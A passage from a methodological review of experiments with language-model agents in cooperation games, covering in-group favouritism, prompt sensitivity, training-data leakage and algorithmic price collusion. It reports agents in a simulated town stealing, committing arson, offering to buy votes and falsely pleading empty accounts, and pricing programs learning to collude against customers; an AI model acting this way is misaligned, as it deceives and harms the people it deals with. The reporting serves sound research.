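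Tonini and Galke also looked at the first round of each match, when agents didn't know whether they were facing a teammate or a rival. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds in the combined condition and Phi4 in 43%, while neither exceeded 29% in any other condition. In the combined condition, two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent that counted only its team's points in that round would gain by cooperating with an unknown opponent if such opponents cooperated less than about 43% of the time. In the team condition, where every opponent was a rival, such an agent would never gain by cooperating. The increase may not be real, because the confidence intervals overlap, but if it is, the goal and the list of opponents could explain it too.

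Mentioning another team might also have an effect by itself. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that people cooperated more within their group when they could compare it with another group, even though that group's results didn't affect theirs. A better test on language models would vary the goal, the mention of a rival team and the list of opponents separately.

The payoffs printed in the paper are inconsistent as well. The payoff table lists −1 for a lone cooperator and 0 for each player under mutual defection, but the prompt lists 0 and 1 for the same outcomes. The prompt's payoffs match the flooding game, where permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.5 or more. With the table's payoffs, a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough, so repeating the experiment with them would make cooperation slightly easier to sustain.

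### Asking for a move or for a program

Tonini and Galke asked the model for every move. A researcher can instead ask it once for a complete strategy and turn that strategy into code. The result is an agent with fixed rules written by a language model. Anyone can read and test the program before using it, and can then run thousands of matches without calling the model again. But the agent can't respond to a situation that its code doesn't cover, and it can't talk unless someone writes that into the program.

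Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, for repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes. ChatGPT-4o then translated the strategies into code. Twelve agents used them to play matches of 1,000 rounds. After each set of matches, a copy of one agent replaced another chosen at random, and agents that earned more were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

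Aggressive agents that made up a third of the starting population took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the style of prompt. If attitude had no effect on success, they would have taken over in a third of runs. Flipping 10% of moves at random raised the range to 15% to 37%, probably because an aggressive move is harder to recognise when it could be a mistake. Without these random errors, aggressive agents that made up two thirds of the starting population took over in 35% to 66% of runs.

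When Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the aggressive ones improved and the cooperative ones performed about as well as before. Two aggressive agents then averaged 2.20 points per round, up from 1.81, because the rewritten strategies cooperated more. Self-criticism, a routine step meant to improve an agent's reasoning, can therefore change which attitude spreads.

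In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger groups and newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They collected 9,216 programs, half from prompts that asked for a "collective" attitude or a synonym and half from prompts that asked for a "selfish" one. They ran each program through all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. In a public goods game, Claude's and GPT's collective programs cooperated about two thirds of the time, but Gemini's only 39%.

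They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. The users played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, the group doubles its members' contributions and divides them equally. In the disaster game, at least half of the members must contribute to prevent a loss. In the resource game, a shared stock regrows unless users take too much. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations. A total payoff of 0% is the worst possible result, and 100% is the best.

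| | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Disaster** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish programs dominated the large groups, which missed most of the possible gains. One reason is that a contributor gets back less of its own contribution in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users by chance, and these groups earn a lot.

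Both studies used programs written by language models, but aggressive programs did badly in the earlier one and selfish programs did well in the later one. Retaliation probably explains much of the difference. In a two-player match, a program can punish the opponent that defected. In the later study, programs saw only how many members had cooperated, so any punishment also hit cooperators. The studies also used different models and prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. *CoopEval* (2026) also reports a case in which selection eliminated models that cooperated more, such as GPT-4o, and lowered everyone's payoffs.

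Neither study by Willis and colleagues shows whether a model would choose the same moves as the program it wrote. Their method is therefore a better guide to systems that run a prewritten strategy than to systems in which a model makes each decision during play.

### Whether language-model agents adapt

Many explanations of cooperation assume that agents respond to their opponents and to the payoffs. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that older models did so only in part. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. The game had a known end and defection was the equilibrium, so this was not necessarily a mistake. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

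GPT-4 failed more clearly in a coordination game where both players scored only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. Its partner alternated between the two options, so GPT-4 could have matched it in every round by doing the same. Instead, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option and matched its partner only half the time. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the pattern correctly from round five, but it acted on its predictions only when the prompt asked for one before each choice. That prompt also improved coordination in an experiment with 195 people.

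#### Evidence from 2026

Newer models still show a gap between what they can work out and what they do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a game where six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with a known probability. A group maximizes its average payoff by contributing nothing when this probability is below 50%, and exactly 20 units per player over the game when it is above.

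In groups of copies of one model, every model except Grok paid about 20 units per player at every risk level above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Great caution might explain paying at low risk, since a disaster would leave a player with nothing, but it can't explain paying at zero risk, where payments benefit no one. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, while the other four models paid between 18 and 37 units.

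The wording of the prompt explains some of this. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk and Qwen paid much less than before, while Grok's payments hardly changed. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at a risk of 10% to paying its full share at 90%. When asked separately during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy earned more at each risk level, but their payments stayed almost the same.

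The models did react to other players. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners that always paid the same amount. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in payments, and the level of risk explained very little. But the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal share they usually paid anyway. Qwen paid more when its partners paid nothing, although the group could no longer reach the target. Qwen and Grok also kept paying after the outcome was already settled. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

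These habits can matter more in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round and Gemini's exact payments left no margin to cover the shortfall. Testing Gemini only with copies of itself would not have revealed this weakness.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection among the five models. In a population of six, which formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than the others in its group. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini's strategy of contributing an equal share when risk was moderate or high. Willis and colleagues found that larger groups favour selfishness, but they kept the population at 512 and increased the number of players in each game, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept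 six players in each game and enlarged the population. The two findings therefore do not necessarily conflict, and a claim that cooperation declines "with size" needs to specify whether it means group size or population size.

Other evidence of adaptation partly reflects what researchers told the agents to do. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running on Gemini Pro lowered their bids together and became less cooperative after a rival broke the pattern. But the researchers had already told them, in the prompt for cooperative play, that lower bids would benefit everyone and that they should match low bids and punish exploitation. When told only to maximize their total payoff over several rounds, the agents changed their actions very slowly. The experiment shows that the agents could reciprocate when instructed, but not that they would have found this strategy themselves.

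Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found little adaptation in Qwen 2.5 models playing a ten-round public goods game. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, whereas people's usually decline. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the final round even when the prompt identified it. The paper is a working draft about an old family of fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Chupilkin's agents, which ran on newer models, often reasoned backwards from a known end, and Teo cites a benchmark in which many models did defect in the last round.

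### Testing an agent before the simulation

Poor adaptation is a bigger problem when the agents stand in for people than when the agents are the subject of study. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with people who played a prisoner's dilemma on the same networks. As the title indicates, agents can match people's overall level of cooperation without matching how individuals behave. A simulation could therefore reproduce the average level of cooperation in one experiment and still mispredict what people would do under different conditions.

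Before putting a model into Blue and Gold, a researcher could have it play the flooding game against three scripted partners. One always floods, one never floods and one plays tit for tat. With the usual payoffs and a stated 90% chance of another round, the model should flood against the first two and show restraint against tit for tat. At a 40% chance, it would score highest against tit for tat by alternating between flooding and restraint. The researcher should give the first few rounds less weight, because the model is still finding out how its partner plays.

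A society made up of copies of an agent that always shows restraint would look peaceful, but changing the payoffs or the length of the game would probably have little effect on how the agents behave. The researcher could still report that the society was peaceful, but couldn't attribute the peace to the incentives.

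## Running the simulation and finding what caused the result

Suppose that agents in Blue and Gold can give each other computing time, and that Blue's agents give more to Blue than to Gold. The group names might have caused this, or the way the agents treated each other in earlier rounds, or a phrase in the prompt. The models might also be repeating what they have read about experiments of this kind. One run can't separate these explanations, but a researcher can do so in six steps:

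1. Fix the hypothesis, the measure and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Run a baseline in which groups can't affect the choice.
3. Change one factor at a time.
4. Repeat every condition.
5. Reword the prompt.
6. Replay the logs to check that the simulation followed the design.

In-group favouritism is a good example for these steps because two 2026 studies tested it on language-model agents and explained it differently.

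### The hypothesis and the baseline

A hypothesis has to rule something out. "Groups affect how agents share" rules out almost no result, whereas a more specific hypothesis could turn out to be false, such as "When giving has a cost, an agent that sees only group labels gives its own group at least 1 point in 10 more than the other group." Writing the hypothesis down in advance prevents the researcher from looking through many measures afterwards and reporting the one that shows an effect.

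*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* used a baseline to separate group favouritism from other habits. The experiment put 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, one agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns, and each column gave one recipient more and the other less. An agent might prefer low column numbers for reasons unrelated to groups, so some trials used two recipients from the same group, where that habit would also show up. Only the difference between these trials and those with a recipient from each group counted as favouritism.

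The agents favoured their own group under three different trade-offs between the two recipients' payoffs. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the agents' choices moved back towards the middle columns, and the difference from the baseline was no longer statistically significant. The move is better evidence here than the loss of significance, which doesn't show that the bias has gone because a noisy experiment can hide one. To claim that it has gone, researchers should show that any remaining bias is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

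The researchers conclude that agents have an intrinsic bias towards their own group, learned from human data, and that a separate norm suppresses it when they deal with people. Their experiment shows that the agents chose differently when the prompt described the other group differently, but it can't establish that explanation. The agents were also dividing points that they couldn't keep, so they lost nothing by favouring their own group.

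### Changing one factor at a time

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether that missing cost matters by running about 4,400 small societies on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see the group labels or the log.

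Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gives to the other candidate. An 8–2 split counts as 6. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when an agent with no history sees the labels. The history effect is how much more it rises when the agent also sees the log of the ten rounds.

In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, as in earlier experiments, while in the other it could keep some. The table shows the results for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

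| | Agent can't keep points | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| **Label effect** | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| **History effect** | 0.42 | 3.77 |

The second version suggests that experience causes favouritism and that the label hardly matters, whereas a researcher who used only the first version would conclude the opposite. The other models mostly followed the same pattern. All 12 models with a label effect above 3 points in the first version had a smaller one in the second, and 13 of the 15 OpenAI models had a positive history effect when giving had a cost.

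Part of this reversal comes from how the label effect is measured. Chen changed the first version's prompt one phrase at a time. Adding the option to keep points led the agent to keep about four of the ten, and the label effect fell from 6.23 to about 2.6. If the agent had divided the remaining six points in the same proportion as before, the effect would still have fallen to about 3.7, so roughly two thirds of the fall came from having fewer points to give and a third from a more even split.

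The history effect has a similar problem, because agents on most models gave more once they had a history. If gpt-4.1-mini gave away six points without a history and all ten with one, about 1.2 of its 3.77 points would come from generosity alone. A researcher should therefore report each group's share of the points given as well as the difference between them. The agents also seem to have built their histories under the same version of the task as the final decisions, so the histories may have differed between versions. Chen used one version for the ten rounds in all later experiments, which removes this problem.

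Each of Chen's comparisons still changes far less at once than Tonini and Galke's did, which varied the agents' goals along with their opponents.

#### Hiding the labels isn't enough

Some favouritism remained when Chen hid the labels but let the agents see their history. The agents could still recognise individuals by name and look up how they had behaved, so Chen gave the two candidates new names and left the history unchanged. Favouritism then fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Most of the remaining favouritism had therefore come from recognising individuals, not from the lasting group bias that earlier work had inferred from such results.

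With the labels visible, the history effect extended to strangers, agents with whom the deciding agent had never dealt. On gpt-4.1-mini, a history of dealings with known agents added 3.49 points of favouritism between two such newcomers. Recognition can't explain this, because only the label linked the newcomers to the history.

#### Writing the history in advance

Live histories differ from society to society, which makes it hard to tell which parts of them matter, so Chen replaced them with scripted ones. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, groups generally favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent, while the outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism towards the agent's own group for four of the models.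 A negative number means the agent favoured the outsider.

| | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-4.1-mini** | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| **gpt-6-astra** | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

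All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that agents have no fixed preference for their own group and instead conform to the behaviour they observe. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the agents were choosing between candidates they knew. An agent whose own group favoured the other one had presumably received little from its own group's members, so it might have been repaying individuals, as 11 of the 15 OpenAI models did in the fourth script. Repeating the third script with newcomers as the candidates would distinguish between the two explanations.

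The scripts also show that a model can split points evenly in a society with a live history and still be capable of favouritism. With live histories, gpt-6-astra split its points 5–5 in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split almost everything evenly too. But gpt-6-astra and Sonnet 5.5 showed strong favouritism when a script supplied a history of it, while Opus 5.5 hardly favoured its own group even after seeing every group favour itself. In a society made up entirely of copies of gpt-6-astra, every agent starts with an even split, so no agent sees favouritism to copy. The same model might behave quite differently in a society that includes other models.

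One of Chen's predictions failed. Chen reasoned that if agents follow what they see their group do, an observer who sees a tournament winner share the prize with the group should become more generous to its other members. On all but the two smallest models, the observer's allocations to those members changed by no more than 0.15 points. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour and that a single act changes only the individual's reputation. This explanation may be right, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

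### Repeating the runs

Agents that have played together share a history, so the eight agents in one of Chen's societies aren't eight independent observations. Chen therefore counted each society as one observation, and usually ran eight societies per condition. For gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect was 3.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.95 to 4.59. This implies that societies typically differed from the average by about a point, and that a single society could easily have shown an effect from about 1 to 6.

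Chen ran 1,115 statistical tests on individual models. If none of the effects were real, about 56 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Chen corrected for this by setting a stricter threshold for the whole set.

#### How uncertain a difference is

In Chupilkin's experiment, 65% of games without messages and 42.5% of games with them ended in an attack. There were 80 games in each condition, and the difference is 22.5 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of games, the standard error of the difference is

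√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.65 × 0.35/80 + 0.425 × 0.575/80) ≈ 0.077.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 15 points, so it runs from roughly 7 to 38 points. The games are therefore good evidence that attacks were less common with messages, but the reduction could be modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many games.

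This calculation treats the 160 games as if they came from a single source, but four models played them. Attacks fell by 5 points for GPT-5, 40 for Gemini, 45 for GPT-5 Mini and 0 for Sonnet. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is four. The four reductions have a standard deviation of about 23 points, so the standard error of their average is about 12. With only four observations, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors in each direction, from about −15 to 60, which includes zero. More games with the same four models would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of its width comes from differences between the models.

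Chen's sample of 15 OpenAI models is larger, but the models come from one company and probably share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

A count of zero attacks is also uncertain. Sonnet never attacked in 20 baseline games, but a model that attacks in 10% of games would go 20 games without attacking about 12% of the time.

#### Emergence World

A realistic simulation takes more resources per run, so researchers can do fewer runs. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built by the company Emergence AI, on which agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents need energy to survive, and they can vote on rules, steal, punch and commit arson. Akkil and colleagues compared five worlds of ten agents each over 15 days. Four of the worlds each ran on a different model,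 and the fifth mixed all four models.

| | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | None |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | Most of any world |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0, all dead within four days | Many |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | Few |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 237 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that the general pattern was consistent across the repeats, although Fortune (2026) described the study as five 15-day simulations with very different outcomes. Their figures come from one representative run per world. They don't give the number of runs or the spread between them, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for any of the differences. If "several" means three, even a perfectly consistent pattern would be modest evidence, because a world with a 40% chance of collapsing would collapse in all three runs about 6% of the time.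 Akkil and colleagues accept this limit and make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

Totals from a single run can also mislead when the worlds last for different lengths of time. The news outlet SAN reported 683 crimes in the Gemini world over 15 days and 183 in the Grok world over four. Gemini's total is nearly four times as high, but both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day. Crimes also made up similar shares of all actions, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

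Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the project's researchers say the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personality traits. The experiment can't show this because all five worlds had the same planned length, and the Grok agents had committed their crimes and died by the fourth day. In their paper, Akkil and colleagues are more careful and present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims.

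The mixed world is the basis for their suggestion that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own world but three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. SAN presented this as Claude learning from the other models to break rules, but one agent committed all three crimes in a single run, so this is very weak evidence. Grok's crime rate changed much more, falling from 4.6% to 0.4%, but this has more than one possible cause. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own world and only three of the ten in the mixed one. Perhaps those three roles gave agents less reason to commit crimes.

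Differences between agents on the same model support this doubt. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 216 of its 237 crimes, and the third committed three. Something other than the model must have caused this difference, such as their roles, relationships or chance. A better test would rotate the models through the roles and repeat each arrangement several times.

The platform also feeds live news and weather to the agents. Akkil and colleagues used the same feed schedule in all five worlds, but agents in runs on different dates could still receive different news. They note that researchers can turn the feeds off, which would be sensible in any experiment meant to find what caused a result.

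### Rewording the prompt

Repeating a run with the same prompt measures only chance variation. Chen's interval for gpt-4.1-mini's history effect runs from 2.95 to 4.59, but when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect was −0.10. The interval is correct for the original prompt but shouldn't be read as describing the model in general.

Chen tried four wordings on all 15 OpenAI models: the original, the plain prose, a compressed list, and a version that replaced "group" with "team". The size of the history effect varied by 2 points or less on only seven models. On nine of the stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the full claim only for those nine. Limiting claims this way is a good rule for other studies too. A finding that disappears when the researcher rephrases the instructions may still hold for one system with one prompt, but it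 isn't a general fact about the agents.

Some wording changes matter less than a researcher might expect. Teo let agents in a public goods game give up some of their own payoff to reduce another agent's, and called this same sanction a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". Calling it a "punishment" did not lower contributions compared with "deduction", and on some models it produced the highest contributions of the four.

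Rewording also serves as a control when a researcher removes an instruction from a prompt. Any edit might change the result, so the researcher has to show that the instruction's content mattered. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment on how fake news spreads, in which the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents that believed the news from 56% to 33%. When Zhou and colleagues rephrased the prompts and repeated the comparison, the gap narrowed from 23 to 16 points, so the instruction itself was responsible for much of the original result.

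### When a model recognises the experiment

The training data of language models includes accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, the minimal-group experiments and most other classic studies. In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that, as a result, behaviour that seems spontaneous in groups of models cannot be distinguished from repetition of that data. They were criticising an experiment in which pairs of agents scored if they chose the same name for something. The agents kept changing partners, and whole populations eventually settled on one name.

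Barrie and Törnberg showed a language model the instructions and asked it three questions. It identified a coordination game, answered that the best strategy is to repeat a move that succeeded, and predicted that players would quickly agree on one choice. The agents might therefore have agreed because they had already learned how such games are supposed to end.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, answer this objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name will win, because all the names are worth the same. When questioned, the models also assumed they had a single partner. If every agent had stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. A small group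 of agents that always used another name could also overturn an established convention, even though the supposedly optimal move was to keep it.

These are good answers to the claim that the agents followed a script throughout, but they are weaker against the milder claim that training taught the agents to repeat what works, a habit that helps any population agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents might have inferred such a strategy and don't consider it a problem for their experiment. They also concede that the objection may be serious for some games. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, most models attributed their choices to the published literature.

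#### How common the problem is

Zhou and colleagues audited 576 simulations from 350 papers. They checked whether the agents had distinct profiles, had a memory and really interacted, whether the prompt avoided steering them and hid the study's purpose, and whether the researchers compared the results with real human behaviour. They found that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one check. Six recent models identified the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. A simulation passed this test if no more than two of the six models recognised the experiment. Strategic games had the lowest pass rate, 17.3%, because most of them are famous.

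Language models also judged whether the prompts steered the agents, and flagged 50.6% of the prompts. This figure is less reliable because it depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6-Terra approved 28% of the prompts, while Gemini-3.7-Flash approved 73%. Zhou and colleagues also report that recognition rose from 50.8% in a pilot study with older models, and conclude that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot covered 39 papers chosen in a different way, which may explain some of the rise.

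They also reproduced five published experiments with stricter controls. Several effects shrank or disappeared, including the spread of fake news. In another experiment, groups of three agents formed, 61% of the time, a pattern of friends and enemies predicted by a well-known theory. The rate fell to 34% when the agents had profiles, had to work out relationships from conversation, and no longer received prompts that revealed the theory. Zhou and colleagues chose experiments that broke their rules, so these five can't be used to estimate how often published results would fail. Their checks also apply only to claims about human society.

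#### Controls that test for repetition

A researcher needs to know whether AI agents are responding to incentives or repeating textbook answers. Knowing that an agent recognizes the game doesn't settle this, because the agent may still choose its moves based on the payoffs. A more informative test is one in which the incentives and the textbook answer lead to different choices.

Chen's third script tests whether models simply repeat published findings on favouritism. Those experiments found that people favour their own group, but every model favoured the other group after seeing members of its own group do so. This rules out the simplest form of the objection that models repeat their training data, but not every form, since that data also covers conformity and reciprocity.

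A known difference between people and agents can also help show what caused a result. When people can punish each other in a public goods game, their final contributions rise by about 12 tokens. In Teo's experiments with language models, the option to punish lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents clearly weren't reproducing the famous human result, which counts against repetition as an explanation but also makes them poor substitutes for people in that game.

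The flooding game uses the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, so a model is likely to recognise them. A researcher could keep the story and the layout but lower the payoff for flooding alone from 5 to 2. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice if the other side is more likely than not to show restraint too. An agent that floods in both versions, even when it has good reason to expect restraint, is probably repeating the standard answer to the prisoner's dilemma.

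### Replaying the logs

These comparisons mean little if the program didn't run as intended. Before reporting any number, Chen used a checker that replayed each society from its raw log. It confirmed that the simulation had sent every prompt the design required exactly once, and it accounted for every entry in the log. The results rest on 3.3 million calls to models, too many for a person to read, so an automatic check is the only practical way to find a decision that is missing or recorded twice.

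For Blue and Gold, the checker should recalculate every payoff from the recorded moves, confirm that each agent saw the payoffs the program then applied, and confirm that no message reached an agent before its sender wrote it. It should also save the exact model version and the full prompt, because developers retire old models and a later researcher may have no other way to learn what an agent saw.

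Researchers can also use logs to correct their labels. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues had a language model search everything the agents said and did for deception, then compared its findings with the record of each agent's credits and actions. The model flagged 28 cases in the mixed world, but the record confirmed only 12. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft or arson. Agents in the Grok world also made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but the logs confirmed only two purchases across all five worlds.

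The same check revealed conflict over resources in the most peaceful world. Claude's agents committed no crimes, but in 18 confirmed cases, more than in any other world, an agent told others that it had no credits left and asked for more while its account still held some. A researcher who counted only thefts, punches and arson would have missed these cases.

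## Comparing simulated results with real conflicts and deployed systems

A researcher who knows what caused a result in a simulation still doesn't know whether the same cause operates elsewhere. This is the problem of external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. How serious this is depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### Four kinds of claim

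Suppose Blue and Gold flood the queue in 60% of simulated rounds, and a message channel lowers this to 40%. A researcher could use this result to support four different claims about a real cluster that two companies share.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Possibility** | Messages can reduce flooding | A simulation that ran as designed and whose rules don't dictate the result |
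| **Direction** | Messages reduce flooding on real clusters | The same effect under varied assumptions, and a comparison of similar real clusters with and without messages |
| **Size** | Messages cut flooding by a third | Payoffs and agents that match the real ones, and a similar effect in real data |
| **Forecast** | The companies will flood in 40% of rounds next month | Predictions made before the event and checked over many cases |

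A simulation can show the correct direction of an effect but be badly wrong about its size. If a failed job is far more damaging to the real companies than it was to Blue and Gold, the companies may rarely flood even without messages, so a channel would prevent little flooding. Forecasting the level of flooding is harder still because it depends on every factor at once. If one company doubles its workload, flooding might rise after the companies add a channel, even though the channel itself reduces flooding.

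The comparisons with soybeans, cleaner fish and two groups in Papua New Guinea were mostly about whether simulated and real effects went in the same direction. Pricing programs can be tested more fully because researchers have both simulated them and measured what happened when real sellers adopted them.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gains customers by undercutting the other, but they earn more if both keep their prices high. Their cooperation therefore comes at their customers' expense, and economists call it collusion when the threat of punishment sustains it.

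In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude on their own. In the basic version, two programs each chose one of 15 prices in every period, and each was then shown the other's price. They couldn't send messages, and they started with no knowledge of the market.

The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the two prices in the previous period. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one entry:

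new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit when each program plays the one-round equilibrium, to 100%, the profit of a monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, and the average profit for each combination ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, profits averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions.

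High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. The price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

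They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory can't punish a price cut, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter price cuts by programs that give little weight to future profits. In both cases, most of the extra profit disappeared. At a discount factor of 0.35, only 16% remained, and up to 12% could come from rounding, since the programs could choose only certain prices. Chupilkin's experiment with language models had no such control.

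The two pricing programs never learned permanent retaliation, which many theoretical models of collusion assume. They sometimes tried prices at random, so under permanent retaliation a single random price would have started a long price war. They learned to forgive instead, and two societies must do much the same if their software sometimes makes mistakes.

The simulation provides strong evidence that collusion is possible without communication. It also supports some claims about what raises or lowers the profit gain within the model. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and to less than 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random.

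Real programs might take a long time to learn to collude. At typical settings, the simulated programs needed about 850,000 periods, which would be eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Profits began to rise well before the end. Training in advance could save some time, but less than one might expect, because the programs mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level. Calvano and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and ask for more research on its external validity.

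### What happened at German petrol stations

Machine-learning pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany was convenient for studying it because stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. The same rule lets a pricing program immediately identify which rival has cut its price, so the programs have the perfect tracing that Blue lacked when several societies shared its cluster.

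No public record lists the stations that bought the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers looked for changes in four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
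- how fast it responded to rivals
- how it responded to the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might also have differed from other stations in ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from the brand's headquarters. That support should make adoption more likely without depending on the quality of any one manager. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and wholesale cost, by about 15%.

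In markets with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when every station had adopted than when none had. When only some had adopted, margins didn't rise. Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

#### Competing explanations

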